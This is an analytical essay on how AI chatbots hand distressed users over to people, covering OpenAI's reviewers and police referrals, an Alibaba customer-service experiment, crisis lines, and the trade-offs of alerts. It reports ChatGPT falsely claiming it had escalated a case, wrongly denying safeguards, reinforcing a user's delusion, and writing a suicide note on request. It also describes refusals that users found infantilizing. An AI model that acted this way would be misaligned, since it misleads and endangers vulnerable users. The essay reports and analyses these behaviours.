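A user who believes that help is on the way may stop looking for it. In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of a conversation in which ChatGPT falsely encouraged that belief. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, had become convinced over three weeks of talking to ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he realized that the discovery was false, he wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside the company, and kept assuring him that it had.

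ChatGPT had not filed any such report, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no way to file one. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and received several automated replies before he reached a person.

The chatbot can falsely claim to have made a report because a language model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and "I've reported this" is a likely reply to someone who asks for a report. Separate software flags conversations and passes them to reviewers, and the chatbot may have no information about what that software has done. It can therefore also wrongly deny that a safeguard exists or will be used. It told NPR's producer that Trusted Contact didn't exist. In the teen assessment, it told a tester on a linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, although the parental alerts were on.

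That second kind of error could do lasting damage. If a 16-year-old confides in ChatGPT after such a promise and her mother then gets an email, she learns that the promise was worthless. She may not confide in a chatbot again, or in a school counselor who makes a similar promise the next year.

Training a model not to make these claims would help, but having the app tell users about a handover is more reliable. The app could show a notice only after the software has sent the case to a reviewer. The chatbot could then refer to the notice and claim nothing further.

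### Threats to other people

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sent conversations in which a user might hurt somebody else to a small team of reviewers. The team could ban the account, and OpenAI said it might tell the police if the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not report users at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

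Two months before that announcement, in June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later committed the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary told the Canadian government after the February 2026 attack that an automated system had flagged the account and that staff had then considered referring it to the police. OpenAI did not report it because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

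According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees read the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence. Some of them saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm to others and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders applied a higher threshold and decided against it. The Next Web credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate.

This case is almost the reverse of what Raine's parents allege. The detector worked, and people read the conversations in a system designed for that purpose. The handover failed at the last decision, when OpenAI chose not to alert the police. Banning the account may have made matters worse, because the perpetrator opened a second one, which OpenAI found only after the police released the perpetrator's name. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized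 to the town in April 2026 for not having alerted the police.

The decision is easy to judge harshly in hindsight, but the reviewers couldn't know which of the violent conversations they read would end in violence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned whose owners never hurt anyone. Mass shootings are far rarer than suicidal crises, so the earlier arithmetic of rare events applies even more strongly here. Still, the company overruled people who had read the conversations and judged the risk to be imminent, and that counts against its decision.

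OpenAI has since loosened the standard. O'Leary wrote that it no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published that April, gives the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The word "credible" does not add a hurdle, since reviewers were already applying that test in 2025. The important change is that OpenAI now looks for a risk rather than a plan, because someone can be dangerous without having described a plan to a chatbot. The commitment is also firmer, since OpenAI said in August 2025 that it "may" refer such cases and now says that it notifies the police.

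Automated systems now flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior, and can dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user. Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and deciding whether to contact the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is about 15 a week on a service with more than a billion weekly users. Rijo notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell how much the looser standard has changed the number of referrals. It also didn't disclose how many cases its staff reviewed, which countries the referrals went to or how many led to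 charges. Without the outcomes, there is no way to estimate how many of the people referred were dangerous.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerns a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, whose messages to ChatGPT over a two-month period allegedly described plans for killing his son, a boy of eight, and for attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the man, and he spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies the accusation.

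If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer fairly objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A violent message can look different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or had spent an hour encouraging the user's anger. A sister who gets a vague alert can phone and ask what is going on, but a judge deciding whether to keep a man in jail needs the whole conversation.

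OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Each report will include examples with names removed and what the company calls relevant data, but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or any error rate.

### Consent, privacy and unsafe relatives

Trusted Contact depends most on the user's consent, while police referrals happen without it. The user chooses a contact, who must agree, and either of them can withdraw. Linking a teenager's account to a parent's is also formally voluntary, and the teenager can undo it at any time, though a parent who pays for the phone may leave them little choice.

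An alert system protects fewer users when it gives them more control. An alert that anyone can switch off won't reach the family of someone determined to hide a suicide plan. A company could cover more people by alerting relatives without permission, but users who then kept quiet about suicide would get neither the alert nor a referral to a crisis line. This is a good reason to keep alerts opt-in for adults, even though they reach fewer people, provided the company tells users the feature exists. A threat to somebody else is different, because the person at risk has had no say in what the user keeps private.

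It is harder to decide how much an alert should reveal. OpenAI withholds the conversation to protect the user's privacy, and most people would say less to a chatbot if they thought a parent might read it. But an alert with no details is hard to act on, and Common Sense Media wants each one to include the time of the conversation and more about its content. A reasonable compromise would be to give the time and the level of risk, such as whether the teenager mentioned a plan, without quoting anything. The parent would then know whether to check on the teenager immediately or talk later.

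Even a well-worded alert can endanger someone if it goes to the wrong relative. The fictional 14-year-old in the teen assessment lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An email to her father would have counted as a success in a test of whether alerts arrive, but for a real girl in her position it might have been the most dangerous thing the system could do.

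In the earlier formula for emotional risk, h is the share of the harm that a handover averts, and for her it would be negative. An average across teenagers can hide cases like hers. Suppose an alert averts half the expected harm for 95% of teenagers and doubles it for the other 5%. Alerting every parent would then harm one family in twenty, even though the average h would be 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1, or about 0.43, which looks like a strong case for doing so.

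A human reviewer is well placed to prevent this, because a teenager who fears a parent will often say so in the same conversation. The reviewer could withhold the alert and have ChatGPT show a child protection hotline along with the crisis line. But not every teenager will mention the abuse, and a reviewer who treats every complaint about a strict father as a sign of danger would withhold many alerts that could have helped.

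Another solution would be to let teenagers name somebody else, such as an aunt or a teacher, before a crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight. Parental oversight would reassure most families, but it could also let an abusive parent reject the teenager's choice.

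## What happens after a person takes over

Most research on handover stops at the moment of transfer, before the relative, reviewer or customer-service worker who receives the case has done anything with it. One exception is an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where workers supervised an AI agent and took over when it ran into trouble. Customers were asking about matters such as refunds and payments, so the setting was very different from crisis care. But the experiment compared handovers for technical problems with handovers for emotional ones, and followed both to the end of the conversation.

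### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The participants were 647 freelance workers who answered customers' messages remotely, typically serving about three customers at a time. For two weeks they worked as usual. For the next 17 days, a randomly chosen 302 also supervised an AI agent on a small set of standardized chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were simple enough for the agent.

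Two programs monitored the agent's chats. One looked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the competence of whoever was answering. The other looked for changes in what the customer wanted, such as a move from a payment question to one the agent couldn't handle. Either program could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it. Workers could also watch the chats and take over whenever they thought the agent was about to fail.

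Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, the overall comparison is good evidence of the combined effect of the agent and its supervisors. Together they finished the standardized chats about 15% faster than workers alone, but the average customer rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not clearly change, although a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found an increase of 2.5 percentage points. On the chats that supervisors handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points. Supervisors also switched away from those chats less often, so the agent may have let them give more attention to the customers who needed a person from the start.

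### Outcomes by type of handover

Wang and colleagues then paired each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. A person took over in 65% of the supervised chats. The table shows how each type differed from its matched chats.

| Type of handover | Supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, started by the software | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
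| Emotional, started by the software | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

Wang and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages, which gives 41% for emotional handovers. Converting the logarithm correctly gives 50%.

When the problem was technical, a person could still resolve the chat successfully, though it took some extra time. Emotional handovers had the worst results on every measure. Those that workers started themselves, usually earlier in the conversation, did less damage. The differences in duration and repeat contacts are too large to be due to chance, but the 0.40-point difference in ratings could be, because few customers left ratings (446 in the emotional comparison and 418 in the worker-started one).

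Customers whom the agent served alone (bottom row) were nearly as dissatisfied as those in the emotional handovers, and there were four times as many of them. When each change in rating is weighted by the number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, and emotional handovers for less than a fifth. Most of the dissatisfaction therefore never triggered either monitor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customers served by the agent alone disliked its style, since they came back no more often than the customers of human workers.

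### How hard the workers tried

To find out why emotional handovers went badly, the researchers measured what workers did after taking over. A language model scored the content of their messages, and its scores agreed well with those of two research assistants on a sample of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Emotional | Technical | Started by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
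| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Average delay before a reply | 21.0 s | 20.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Chats with proactive help | 44% | 58% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that workers put less effort into chats they thought were beyond saving. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after learning that their efforts make no difference. The drop in proactive help is the best evidence for this. Workers' empathy stayed the same, so a manager who checked only whether they sounded kind would have missed the problem.

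Some of the other evidence is weaker. The extra one-second delay is within the margin of error. Workers had a low share of the exchanges in emotional cases mostly because they joined late. They had about five exchanges with the customer in both types of handover, but the agent had already had roughly seven in the emotional cases and three in the technical ones. Workers may also have asked fewer questions because the agent had already asked them.

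Pay could also be part of the explanation. Workers earned the same for a standardized chat whether they finished it or the agent did. Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the other chats. A worker who spent ten minutes calming an angry customer gained little and could have used the time to finish another chat. Nobody asked the workers their reasons, so the experiment can't distinguish discouragement from a sensible response to the pay.

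### Why the emotional cases look so bad

Alibaba randomly assigned which workers had the agent, but not which chats ended in which type of handover. A chat counted as an emotional handover because the customer had become upset. Its matched chat was similar at the start in problem type, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the customer's and worker's records. Most customers in the matched chats probably never became upset.

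This could produce a large gap even if the agent and the worker did nothing wrong. Suppose one customer in ten gets upset no matter who answers, and these customers give an average rating of 2.5 while the rest average 3.7. A group of matched customers would then average 3.58. The upset customers alone would average 1.08 points lower, a larger gap than the 0.93 that Wang and colleagues found. The randomized comparison shows that ratings fell overall, so the agent did make some customers less satisfied. It is unknown how much of the 0.93 the agent caused and how much the workers failed to repair.

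The ratings have another weakness. Customers rated 23% of the chats in the emotional comparison and 15% to 17% in each of the others. If angry customers are more likely to leave a rating, the average exaggerates the fall.

The same problem affects the argument for taking over early. Workers chose which chats to take over, and some of those customers might never have become upset anyway. To test whether timing matters, Alibaba could have made the sentiment monitor more sensitive for a random half of the agent's chats and compared all the chats in each half. It could also have left some upset customers with the agent to test whether a person helped them. Without either test, early takeover is a plausible idea that fits the data, though it is inexpensive enough to be worth trying in customer service.

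The agent is also more than two years old. A current model would probably cause fewer technical handovers, so emotional ones would make up a larger share of the total. Halving the number of technical handovers in the experiment would have raised the emotional share from 13% to 20%.

### Frustration and suicidal crisis

Despite the results of this experiment, people may still be able to help a distressed user after a chatbot hands over. The Taobao customers were often upset with the agent itself, and they blamed the worker who replaced it. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be on good terms with the chatbot and wary of the stranger who takes over. Success is also measured differently. On Taobao, a customer who makes contact again within a week counts as a failure, but for a crisis service, a caller who rings again the next night instead of taking an overdose is a success.

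Late takeover is also dangerous in a crisis because the user may already have acted. The refund experiment's finding about effort may also apply here, since a reviewer or counselor who thinks a case is hopeless might keep a sympathetic tone while doing less to solve the problem. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

### The people who read flagged ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's reviewers never speak to a distressed user whose chat reaches them. They read the chat and decide what to do, and the outcome depends on whether they get to it in time.

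For part of 2025, OpenAI may have had no one looking for users in distress. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This fits the Raine family's allegation that no one acted on their son's self-harm scores. The reviewers OpenAI described that August handled threats to other people and were trained in the company's usage policies, which is closer to content moderation than to clinical work.

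Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that had to go through millions of messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of reviewing each Trusted Contact case in under an hour, unless those cases go to other staff or to the front of the queue. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how long the cases actually wait, including the slowest 5%.

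Waiting times rise sharply as a team gets close to its limit. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to read, the average time from a case's arrival to a decision, for one reviewer, is

1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can read per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At five minutes a case, μ is 12. With 9 arrivals an hour, the average time is 20 minutes. With 11 it is an hour, and with 11.5 it is two hours, although the workload has grown by less than 5%. At 12 or more, the queue never clears.

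A large team that shares one queue copes better with random variation, but not with a surge. If 100 reviewers can read 1,200 cases an hour and 1,320 arrive each hour through an eight-hour night, 960 cases are waiting by morning. The whole team needs 48 minutes to clear them, so a new case waits for nearly all of the promised hour. Reviewers can read the highest-scoring conversations first, but then the cases that the detector underestimated wait longest.

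A company under this pressure can hire more reviewers or raise the threshold for handing a conversation to a person. Raising the threshold immediately improves the reported waiting times, but the people the system no longer flags don't appear in any statistic.

### Strain on the reviewers

Reading distressing messages all day can harm the people who take over. The best-documented cases come from a different job, labeling harmful text so that models could learn to avoid it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated the conditions of workers in Kenya who did this for ChatGPT. Richard Mathenge led one of the Nairobi teams from 2021, working nine hours a day, five days a week. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes him as scarred by the work.

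More recent reports concern people who read users' chats for other purposes. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) found that contractors who review prompts for Microsoft's Copilot see a stream of requests for sexual images. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) found that people read ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Because these readers have a different task and may see a conversation long after it took place, users who hear about them may be wrong to assume that somebody would notice if they were in danger. A company that employs such readers should at least give them a quick way to pass on a crisis they come across.

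None of these reports measures how strain affects a crisis reviewer's decisions. Strain could slow reviewers down or numb them to all but the most graphic messages, and either effect would raise the error rate, e, in the handover rule.

Wang and colleagues discuss whether the workers who supervise an AI agent should specialize in that or also handle ordinary cases. Specialists might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly, but they would deal mostly with frustrated customers and could become emotionally exhausted. They would also gradually lose the skills that come from handling ordinary cases. Workers who do both jobs keep those skills but may react later. Suicide cases strengthen the argument for specialists, because the judgment takes training, and also the argument for limiting their hours.

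### Deferring to the flag

A reviewer can protect users from the detector's mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

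Reviewers of flagged conversations could err in the opposite direction, by dismissing flags too readily. In the worked example with a positive predictive value of 12%, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 88% of the time. After weeks of false alarms, it becomes reasonable to guess at first that a flagged user is probably another novelist, and a tired reviewer may not check further. No one has measured either error among people who review chatbot conversations, and the two errors call for opposite remedies.

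Reviewers whose queue contains only flagged conversations know the detector's verdict before they read anything. This rules out a common suggestion in medicine, which is to have the doctor decide before seeing the machine's answer. The company could mix in some unflagged conversations and hide the scores. Reviewers would then have to judge each conversation for themselves, and the company could compare their verdicts with the detector's. If one conversation in ten were unflagged, the workload would rise by about 11%.

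The flag may also have affected the workers at Alibaba. If they could see that a chat was being handed over because the customer was upset, some may have expected to fail before reading it. A flag that also described the unsolved problem ("refund is 55 short, customer has asked twice") might have prompted a more practical response.

### Whether crisis lines help

For most users in distress, the person who takes over is a counselor on a crisis line. The evidence that these lines help is encouraging but lacks control groups. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centers. Callers were significantly less suicidal at the end of the call than at the beginning. Among the 380 reached again within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall. When asked an open question about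 what had been helpful, 44 of them (12%) said the call had stopped them from killing or harming themselves.

The study had no comparison group, and a suicidal crisis often eases without any call. The 65% of callers whom the researchers didn't follow up may have done worse. If none of them would have given the same answer, the figure falls from 12% to 4%. The 44 callers gave that answer unprompted, though, so others may have felt the same and mentioned something else. The lines probably prevent some deaths, but we can't reliably estimate h, the share of the harm that a handover averts, from these data.

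All of these people had also decided to call, whereas a chatbot refers many people who haven't and who may prefer to keep talking to it. A handover to a line can therefore work poorly even if the line works well for those who call.

The US Department of Health and Human Services reported in July 2023 that the average wait for an answer on the national crisis line had fallen from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 41 seconds in the year after the country adopted the number 988. Some people may still have waited much longer at busy times.

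Successful referrals could lengthen those times. The American line received almost 5 million calls, texts and chats in that first year, or about 95,000 a week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure of 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a seventh of them were in the United States, and a quarter of those contacted the line because of a referral, it would receive about 48,000 extra contacts a week, an increase of about 50% over 2023. Both shares are guesses, and some of those users already call. But an AI company that improved its referrals without helping to pay for counselors could lengthen the wait for everybody, including people who have never used a chatbot.

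### What the next person needs to know

In one of Wang and colleagues' example chats, context gets lost in the handover. A customer explains that she paid 653 but was refunded only 598, and sends a screenshot. The agent replies that the refund has gone through and there is no issue. A worker then takes over and asks her to confirm the order number, and she has to repeat that she paid 653. The worker finds that the refund request left out a service fee and returns the rest of the money, and the customer thanks the worker warmly. A note with the two amounts, the order number and the agent's mistaken answer would have spared her the repetition.

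Having to repeat oneself after a handover is worse in a crisis, because the person may have taken months to speak up the first time. Someone who has finally typed that she has a suicide plan may not say it again to a stranger who opens with "How can I help you today?"

Passing on the whole conversation doesn't help if the person taking over has no time to read it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the exchange in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery ran to more than a million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, left almost 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, Michigan Public reported.

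The reviewer therefore depends on a summary and can notice only what it includes. OpenAI already has a model that writes short safety notes about earlier chats for ChatGPT to read. These notes could also help a human reviewer if they quoted the user's most important sentences and gave the time of each. A paraphrase such as "user expressed suicidal intent" doesn't show whether the user said it last night or last year, or whether he was talking about himself. A reviewer who can read the quotation can catch the model's mistake.

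The note should also include the chatbot's replies. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A reviewer who saw only Brooks's messages would have found a man with strange beliefs, and might have sent him a crisis number. The replies would have shown the reviewer that the chatbot was reinforcing his delusion and that the most urgent step was to stop the chatbot.

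Other useful details depend on who receives the case. A reviewer deciding whether to alert a parent needs to know whether the teenager has said anything about being afraid at home. A crisis counselor needs to know whether the caller has the means to act and what has already failed to help, but doesn't need the user's account history. When a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line, it could offer to draft a few sentences for the user to edit and text to the line. The user would then decide whether to share anything, and the chatbot's operator and the crisis line would not need any link between them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a trial would be fairly easy to run.

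### Learning how cases end

A reviewer who never finds out what happened to the user can't learn from the decision. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wants OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Giacomazzo reports her request in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, along with Altman's position that OpenAI follows expert guidance but experts are unsure how best to handle these crises.

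If Altman is right about the experts, that strengthens Reiley's case, because the experts lack conversations with a known outcome. Studying only people who died would be misleading, though, because many survivors may have written the same things and received the same replies. Researchers would need to compare each conversation from a user who died with several from similar users who lived, and look for differences in what the chatbot said, whether a person took over and how quickly. They would also need consent from families and a way to protect the friends and relatives the users wrote about.

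## What is lost when a system hands over too often or too seldom

A bank's chatbot that passed every question to staff would never give a wrong answer, but the bank would have no reason to run it. For handovers triggered by uncertainty, researchers show this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases a system keeps against its coverage, the share of all cases it keeps. To draw the curve, a tester moves the handover threshold from one extreme to the other and records both figures at each step. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and a colleague.

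### Ten questions at a bank

Suppose the chatbot receives ten questions. Its chance of answering wrongly is 60% on the hardest, then 40%, 30%, 20% and 15% on the next four, 10% on two more and 5% on the last three. If it answers all ten, the bank can expect two wrong answers.

A good uncertainty signal ranks the questions in that order, so the hardest go to staff first. The first handover prevents an expected 0.6 errors, the second 0.4 and the third 0.3. The eighth prevents 0.05 but takes as much staff time as the first. If an error costs as much as four reviews, as in the earlier example, the bank should stop after three handovers.

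The table shows the expected error rate among the questions the chatbot keeps. The flawed signal ranks nine questions correctly but scores the hardest one as the safest, so the chatbot hands that one to a person last.

| Handed over | Coverage | Good signal | Flawed signal | Random signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
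| 3 | 70% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| 7 | 30% | 5% | 23% | 20% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 60% | 20% |

With a random signal, the curve is flat, and handovers take up staff time without improving the answers the chatbot still gives. With the flawed signal, the curve falls a little and then climbs because each further handover removes a probably correct answer and leaves the probable error in place.

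*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a signal falls short of a perfect one. If two of the ten answers are wrong, a system with a perfect signal would hand over only those two, leaving no errors among the rest at 80% coverage. With the good signal, the error rate at that coverage is about 13%.

The 60% at the bottom of the flawed column looks worse than it is. By then the chatbot answers one question, so the ten customers can expect 0.6 wrong answers between them, down from 2. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore counts the errors that no person sees as a share of all cases, including the ones handed over. Averaged over every possible threshold, that share is

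(1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the model's accuracy with no handovers. At 80% accuracy, a random signal lets through an average of 10 errors per 100 cases. A signal with an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy, lets through 5.4, and a perfect one 2. A model with 90% accuracy and a random signal would let through 5, so improving the model can do as much as improving the signal.

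### How users experience a referral

The curve measures only errors and coverage. An unneeded transfer takes a few minutes from a bank customer waiting for a clerk, as it did from most of the customers in the tests of such transfers, but it can be more harmful to a user who has just confided something painful.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They asked about refusals, in which a chatbot stops engaging with a subject and often recommends professional help. One man was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He already knew he could do that, and felt "infantilized". A disabled woman avoided the 988 crisis line because it had once checked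 her location and because a call can bring the police to the door.

Another man was angry and sad when ChatGPT redirected him, but later decided that the redirection was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and he thought this made the advice easier to accept. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), survey participants rated the short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07, almost exactly neutral. The examples they rated came mostly from news stories and Reddit posts, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences, so typical refusals may do less harm.

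*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) attributes much of the harm to abruptness. A warm conversation turns into a scripted message, and someone in severe distress may be left alone just after opening up.

These reactions would matter less if referrals led people to call. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and Nguyen's study reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot in a crisis, even when it kept recommending one. One grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. But 60% took a step that clinicians would encourage: 22% used a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to somebody they knew. Only four had been actively suicidal at the time, and a survey can't include anyone who died, so the results are weak evidence about the most dangerous cases.

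The 202 adults in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* had all had recent mental health problems and used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, and nearly all of those people approved of the suggestion. Yet people who got such suggestions more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. In contrast, each step up in how often a chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer was associated with about twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person. This is a good reason to test such suggestions, but it doesn't prove that they work, because a chatbot may suggest friends more often to users who mention having some.

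Low use of crisis lines extends beyond chatbot users. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a national survey in which only 6% of adults in serious distress had ever used 988 for themselves.

### The prospect of being reported

People may also keep quiet to avoid a handover. In the survey of 202 adults, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and worried that nobody would watch him if a hospital admitted her.

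For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026), Ghosh, Tack and colleagues ran two online focus groups in 2022 and 2023 with 30 people aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some feared that relatives would start watching them for warning signs in everyday conversation. Others had been "outed" as suicidal when they tried to get help. An alert to a relative could cause both problems.

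Many people may confide in chatbots without realizing who else can read the conversation. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a third of AI users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people, and only 25% of respondents knew the government could subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result, but the sample was fairly large (1,944 US adults in June 2026, according to CyberInsider). If users confide because they wrongly believe nobody else will see, they may confide less as alerts become better known.

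In Glasner and colleagues' study of the mental health chatbot Sona, participants were warned that their answers could lead to a call. Even so, 13% reported suicidal thoughts in the first phase and 20.5% in the second. Clinicians began trying to reach them after about 11 minutes on average, but reached only 31% of those flagged in the first phase and 42% in the second.

Of the 56 participants whom clinicians never reached in the first phase, 48 talked to the chatbot again after an alert, and 17 were still using it at least 30 days later. Several of the seven participants interviewed from the second phase were glad that a person had called, and one said it felt good that people were concerned. Several were surprised by the call, including some who remembered the warning, and one was uneasy about giving a stranger the numbers of emergency contacts.

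This is mildly reassuring, but people can keep using an app without confiding in it. The study also had no group that wasn't warned about a possible call, so it can't show how many more participants would have admitted to suicidal thoughts without that warning.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She had left a job as a health policy analyst and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. Michigan Public reported that her therapist, parents and best friend did not know how badly she was suffering. The friend found Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop months later.

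Rottenberg used a prompt from Reddit that made ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a long bulleted plan that included seeking professional help and calling 988. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it the third time she asked.

The argument that an alert could have saved her is unusually strong. Her parents were in the same house and already trying to help. She talked to ChatGPT over several months, so even a slow alert might have reached them in time. They could have told her therapist, who was treating her without knowing the most important fact about her condition.

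The opposing argument starts from the fact that Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. Therapists may have to act when a patient is in danger, and one of the clinicians in Tang and colleagues' study tells every patient so at the start. If Rottenberg kept quiet for that reason, she might also have kept quiet with a chatbot under the same duty, or opened another account. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart after a successful career, so an alert to her parents might have been what she dreaded most.

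Reiley nevertheless doubts that confiding in ChatGPT did her daughter any good. She thinks that without it, her daughter would have shared more of her distress with her therapist, her friend or her parents. If Reiley is right, a rule that stopped Rottenberg from talking to ChatGPT about suicide might itself have helped. But Rottenberg might also have told nobody.

### What evidence could decide

The disagreement can be put as a formula. Let d be the share of users in danger who would stop confiding in a chatbot that could send alerts. Let b be the harm that confiding averts by itself, and a the further harm that an alert averts for someone who still confides. Alerts do more good than harm when

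(1 − d) × a > d × b.

If a third of users in danger would stop confiding, an alert has to avert at least half as much harm as the conversation does. If d, the share who would stop, were 21.3%, the same as the share who feared telling a professional, the alert would have to avert about 27% as much. People with that fear may be in more danger than average, in which case the alert would have to avert more. If Rottenberg's mother is right, b is negative for someone like Rottenberg, meaning the conversation does more harm than good, and a helpful alert would then be worth sending whatever d is.

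A company with an alert system could measure d without withholding help from anyone. It could show a random half of its users a prominent notice about alerts, leave the same information only in the help pages for the other half, and compare how many people in each group mentioned suicidal plans. At ChatGPT's estimated rate of 0.15% of users a week, about 235,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of its users, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth. Some people might instead hint at their plans in ways the detector misses, so reviewers would need to read a sample of conversations from both groups.

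Estimating a and b is harder because it requires finding out what happened to people afterwards. A company could introduce alerts in some regions before others and compare rates of hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide and so easier to study. Until somebody does this, both sides are guessing at a and b, the most important quantities in the formula.

### Readiness and restraint

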